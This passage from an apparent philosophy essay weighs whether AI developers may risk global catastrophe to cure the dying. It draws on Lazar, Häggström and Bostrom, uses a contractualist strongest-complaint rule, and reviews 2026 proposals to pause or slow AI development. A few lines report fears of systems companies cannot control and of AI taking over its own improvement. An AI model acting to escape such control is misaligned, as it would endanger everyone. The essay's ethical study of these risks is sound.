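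Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, helps explain why. Allie, a demolition worker, blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, she thought there was a 1 percent chance that someone was there. In another, she heard a voice and put the chance at 80 percent. Lazar thinks Allie wrongs Bruce more seriously in the second version. By going ahead, she shows that she values a life at no more than 1.25 times the profit from the demolition, whereas in the first version she might have valued it at up to a hundred times the profit. She also makes Bruce's survival depend more on luck, which Lazar thinks is bad for him even apart from any anxiety it causes.

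Lazar allows that we may impose some risks on each other as part of a fair system that benefits everyone, as we do by driving. But he thinks this justifies only small and roughly reciprocal risks. A 20 percent risk of killing everybody is not small, and very few people are in a position to impose one.

He also supposes, for the sake of argument, that we may kill one person as a side effect of saving five but not of saving one. He doesn't derive a weight from this, and a contractualist can't add up the five people's claims. But to see how much such a difference would matter, we can count a risk of being killed five times as heavily as an equal chance of being saved. The table shows how far the risk must fall in one year before we have to wait, again assuming that an immediate launch would save Hugo.

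| Risk now | In the average person's interest | Strongest-complaint rule, equal weight | Strongest-complaint rule, danger counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Below 9.3 percent | No reduction is enough | No reduction is enough |
| 20 percent | Below 19.4 percent | No reduction is enough | Below 4 percent |
| 50 percent | Below 49.6 percent | No reduction is enough | Below 40 percent |
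| 90 percent | Below 89.9 percent | Below 80 percent | Below 88 percent |

The extra weight matters at high risks, but it doesn't change the verdict in the original example. To change it, Leila's complaint about the extra 1 percent would have to count more than eighty times as much as an equal loss for Hugo. Anyone who thinks we should wait a year to cut the risk from 20 to 19 percent has to hold either that we may not endanger people for Hugo's sake or that the number of people in danger matters.

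When we give Clara a vaccine with a 0.1 percent risk of death, we don't count that risk five times, because we take it for her own benefit. Leila would also benefit from a successful launch, so if the only alternative were never launching, we could describe the whole 20 percent risk as one we take partly for her. But the extra 1 percent should get the extra weight, because she would be better off waiting and we are hurrying for other people.

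Lazar measures disrespect by how large the agent sincerely believes the risk is. Allie therefore shows less disrespect if she honestly mistakes a human cry for an animal's. By this standard, a developer who sincerely believes the risk is 1 percent shows less disrespect than one who believes it is 20 percent and launches anyway. That may be right about the developers' attitudes, but it gives Leila no reason to prefer the optimistic one, who may be just as likely to kill her.

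Lazar also thinks that Allie wrongs Bruce just as much if he was only one of ten people who might have been in the building, although each of them had an 8 percent chance of being there instead of 80 percent. Lazar suggests that Bruce complains on behalf of everyone who could have been in his place. A contractualist can't allow complaints on behalf of others, but in a catastrophe that would kill everyone, Leila's own risk is the same as the risk that anybody dies, so she doesn't need to speak for others.

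Hugo can reply that a government that forbids the launch stops somebody who was willing to save him. That is a stronger complaint than he would have against a bystander who merely failed to save him. But it is doubtful that he has a claim to a rescue that endangers people who haven't agreed to it.

### Asking people first

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) focuses on whether people have agreed to the risks imposed on them. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it starts to rise and asks the passengers whether to try jumping it. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 percent risk of killing everybody in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, while AI companies have not asked the eight billion people they may be endangering.

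The taxi is a poor model for Hugo's case, because nobody's life depends on the five minutes. Suppose a passenger is having a heart attack and will die if the driver waits. Some people would then think the driver should jump. Now suppose the vehicle is a coach carrying 129 people, one of whom is dying, which is the proportion of people worldwide who will die this year. Jumping gives that person an 80 percent chance of survival and adds 1 percentage point to everyone's risk of death. In expectation, it saves 0.8 lives and causes 1.3 deaths. The strongest-complaint rule gives the same answer for the coach as for the taxi, but many people who would jump in the taxi would hesitate in the coach.

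Häggström also reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI their "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström doesn't give a number for himself but says his limit is far below the present risk, which he thinks is in double digits. He warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks accumulate as they did over the fifty releases.

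He wants developers to have democratic consent from well-informed voters, in elections where the risk from AI is a central issue. He doesn't think they need everyone's informed consent, as a doctor needs a patient's, because giving everyone a veto would lead to the gridlock that Fried described. Nobody asked the rest of the world for consent before physicists tested the first atomic bomb in 1945. By then, a few of the physicists had calculated that it was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but they still wrote in their report that more work was highly desirable.

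Replying to Bostrom in *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He also objects that Bostrom considers only how well people's lives go for them, although many care about what happens to humanity after they die. He expects that the average person, if asked what risk of extinction she would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd and wouldn't say even 1 percent. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but Bostrom doesn't cite one on this question either.

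Häggström thinks Bostrom can promote haste while denying responsibility, by saying that he only worked out what follows from one point of view. Bostrom admits that his models don't settle which date is best overall, and it's reasonable for a philosopher to study one set of interests at a time. But Häggström worries about how policymakers will use the paper, and a disclaimer has little effect on that.

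A contractualist can't simply adopt Häggström's majority vote. The healthy outnumber those who will die within the year by more than a hundred to one, so they would win any vote on whether to wait. Hugo could say that he lost because he was outnumbered, which is the complaint contractualists make against utilitarians on Jones's behalf. A vote is easier to defend as a way of choosing who decides, since Leila could reasonably reject a principle that lets the developer decide alone, just as she could reject one that relied on the developer's own estimate of the risk. Hugo has less reason to want a vote, because organising one takes time he doesn't have.

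### The proposals of 2026

By late 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies were arguing for delay. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Amodei called on September 12 for the industry to slow down when its safeguards can't keep pace. He had seen little point in similar proposals in 2023, when AI systems were much less capable. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches what he calls "critical levels" could reduce the risk substantially if companies use the time for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Two Anthropic employees, Jacob Coxon and Jon Benton, had recently left with warnings. Coxon feared that companies were racing to build systems they might not be able to control, and Benton thought they were spending too little on safety.

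In a passage quoted in International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, Amodei writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" and that building it too fast "is reckless".

If a two-year delay put off the cure for all diseases by two years, about 124 million people would die in the meantime. The average person would still gain if the delay reduced a 20 percent risk by more than about 1.3 percentage points. A substantial reduction would surely be more than that, so if Amodei is right, the delay is in the average person's interest. On the strongest-complaint rule, the answer depends on how soon the cure would come without the delay. If it would come immediately, Hugo's complaint against the delay defeats Leila's. If it is still several years away, nobody can tell who would die because of the delay, and the ex ante complaints against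 it are much weaker.

In November, Anthropic took a small step of this kind. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the meantime, it would move engineers to safety and monitoring, and it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress. Even if the delay put off a cure by the full six weeks, during which about 7 million people die, the average person would gain if it cut a 20 percent risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

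*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles that Amodei wants in American law, including risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. OpenAI's leaders responded by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

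Researchers disagree about when a pause would help most. Bostrom would move quickly until a system is ready and then pause for months or a few years, because safety research progresses fastest when people can study the system itself. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a pause helps most at the start, when one month lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117 and so multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 1.12. The benefit shrinks the later the pause begins, and after about sixteen months a pause does more harm than good, because a dangerous system is already in use and there is little risk left for research to prevent. A pause at the start is worth more than twice as much if companies move their research computers to safety work. The paper grants that a later pause could be better if more capable models made safety research much more productive,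 as Bostrom expects.

What companies do during a pause therefore matters as much as its length. If they don't use the time for safety, Hugo is worse off and Leila gains nothing. If one company pauses alone and a rival launches on the original date, the pause neither protects Leila nor makes Hugo worse off. Bostrom also warns that developers could move to less cooperative countries, that a short pause could become a permanent ban, and that hardware improvements could accumulate and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended. Amodei wants a law partly because voluntary steps bind only the companies that take them. Even his own company may not have slowed much so far. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), published before the November announcement, reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as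 in the previous year.

The developer may also have options besides launching now and waiting. Suppose it could release a system limited to medical research, which would cure Hugo and carry only a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. If life afterwards were worth 9 rather than 10, the limited system would give both Hugo and Leila a prospect worth 8.55. An immediate full launch would give each of them 8, and waiting would give Leila 8.1 and Hugo nothing. The ex ante Pareto principle would then select the limited system, and the developer couldn't cite Hugo as a reason to launch the more dangerous one. Nobody yet knows whether a system could be both that good at medicine and that safe.
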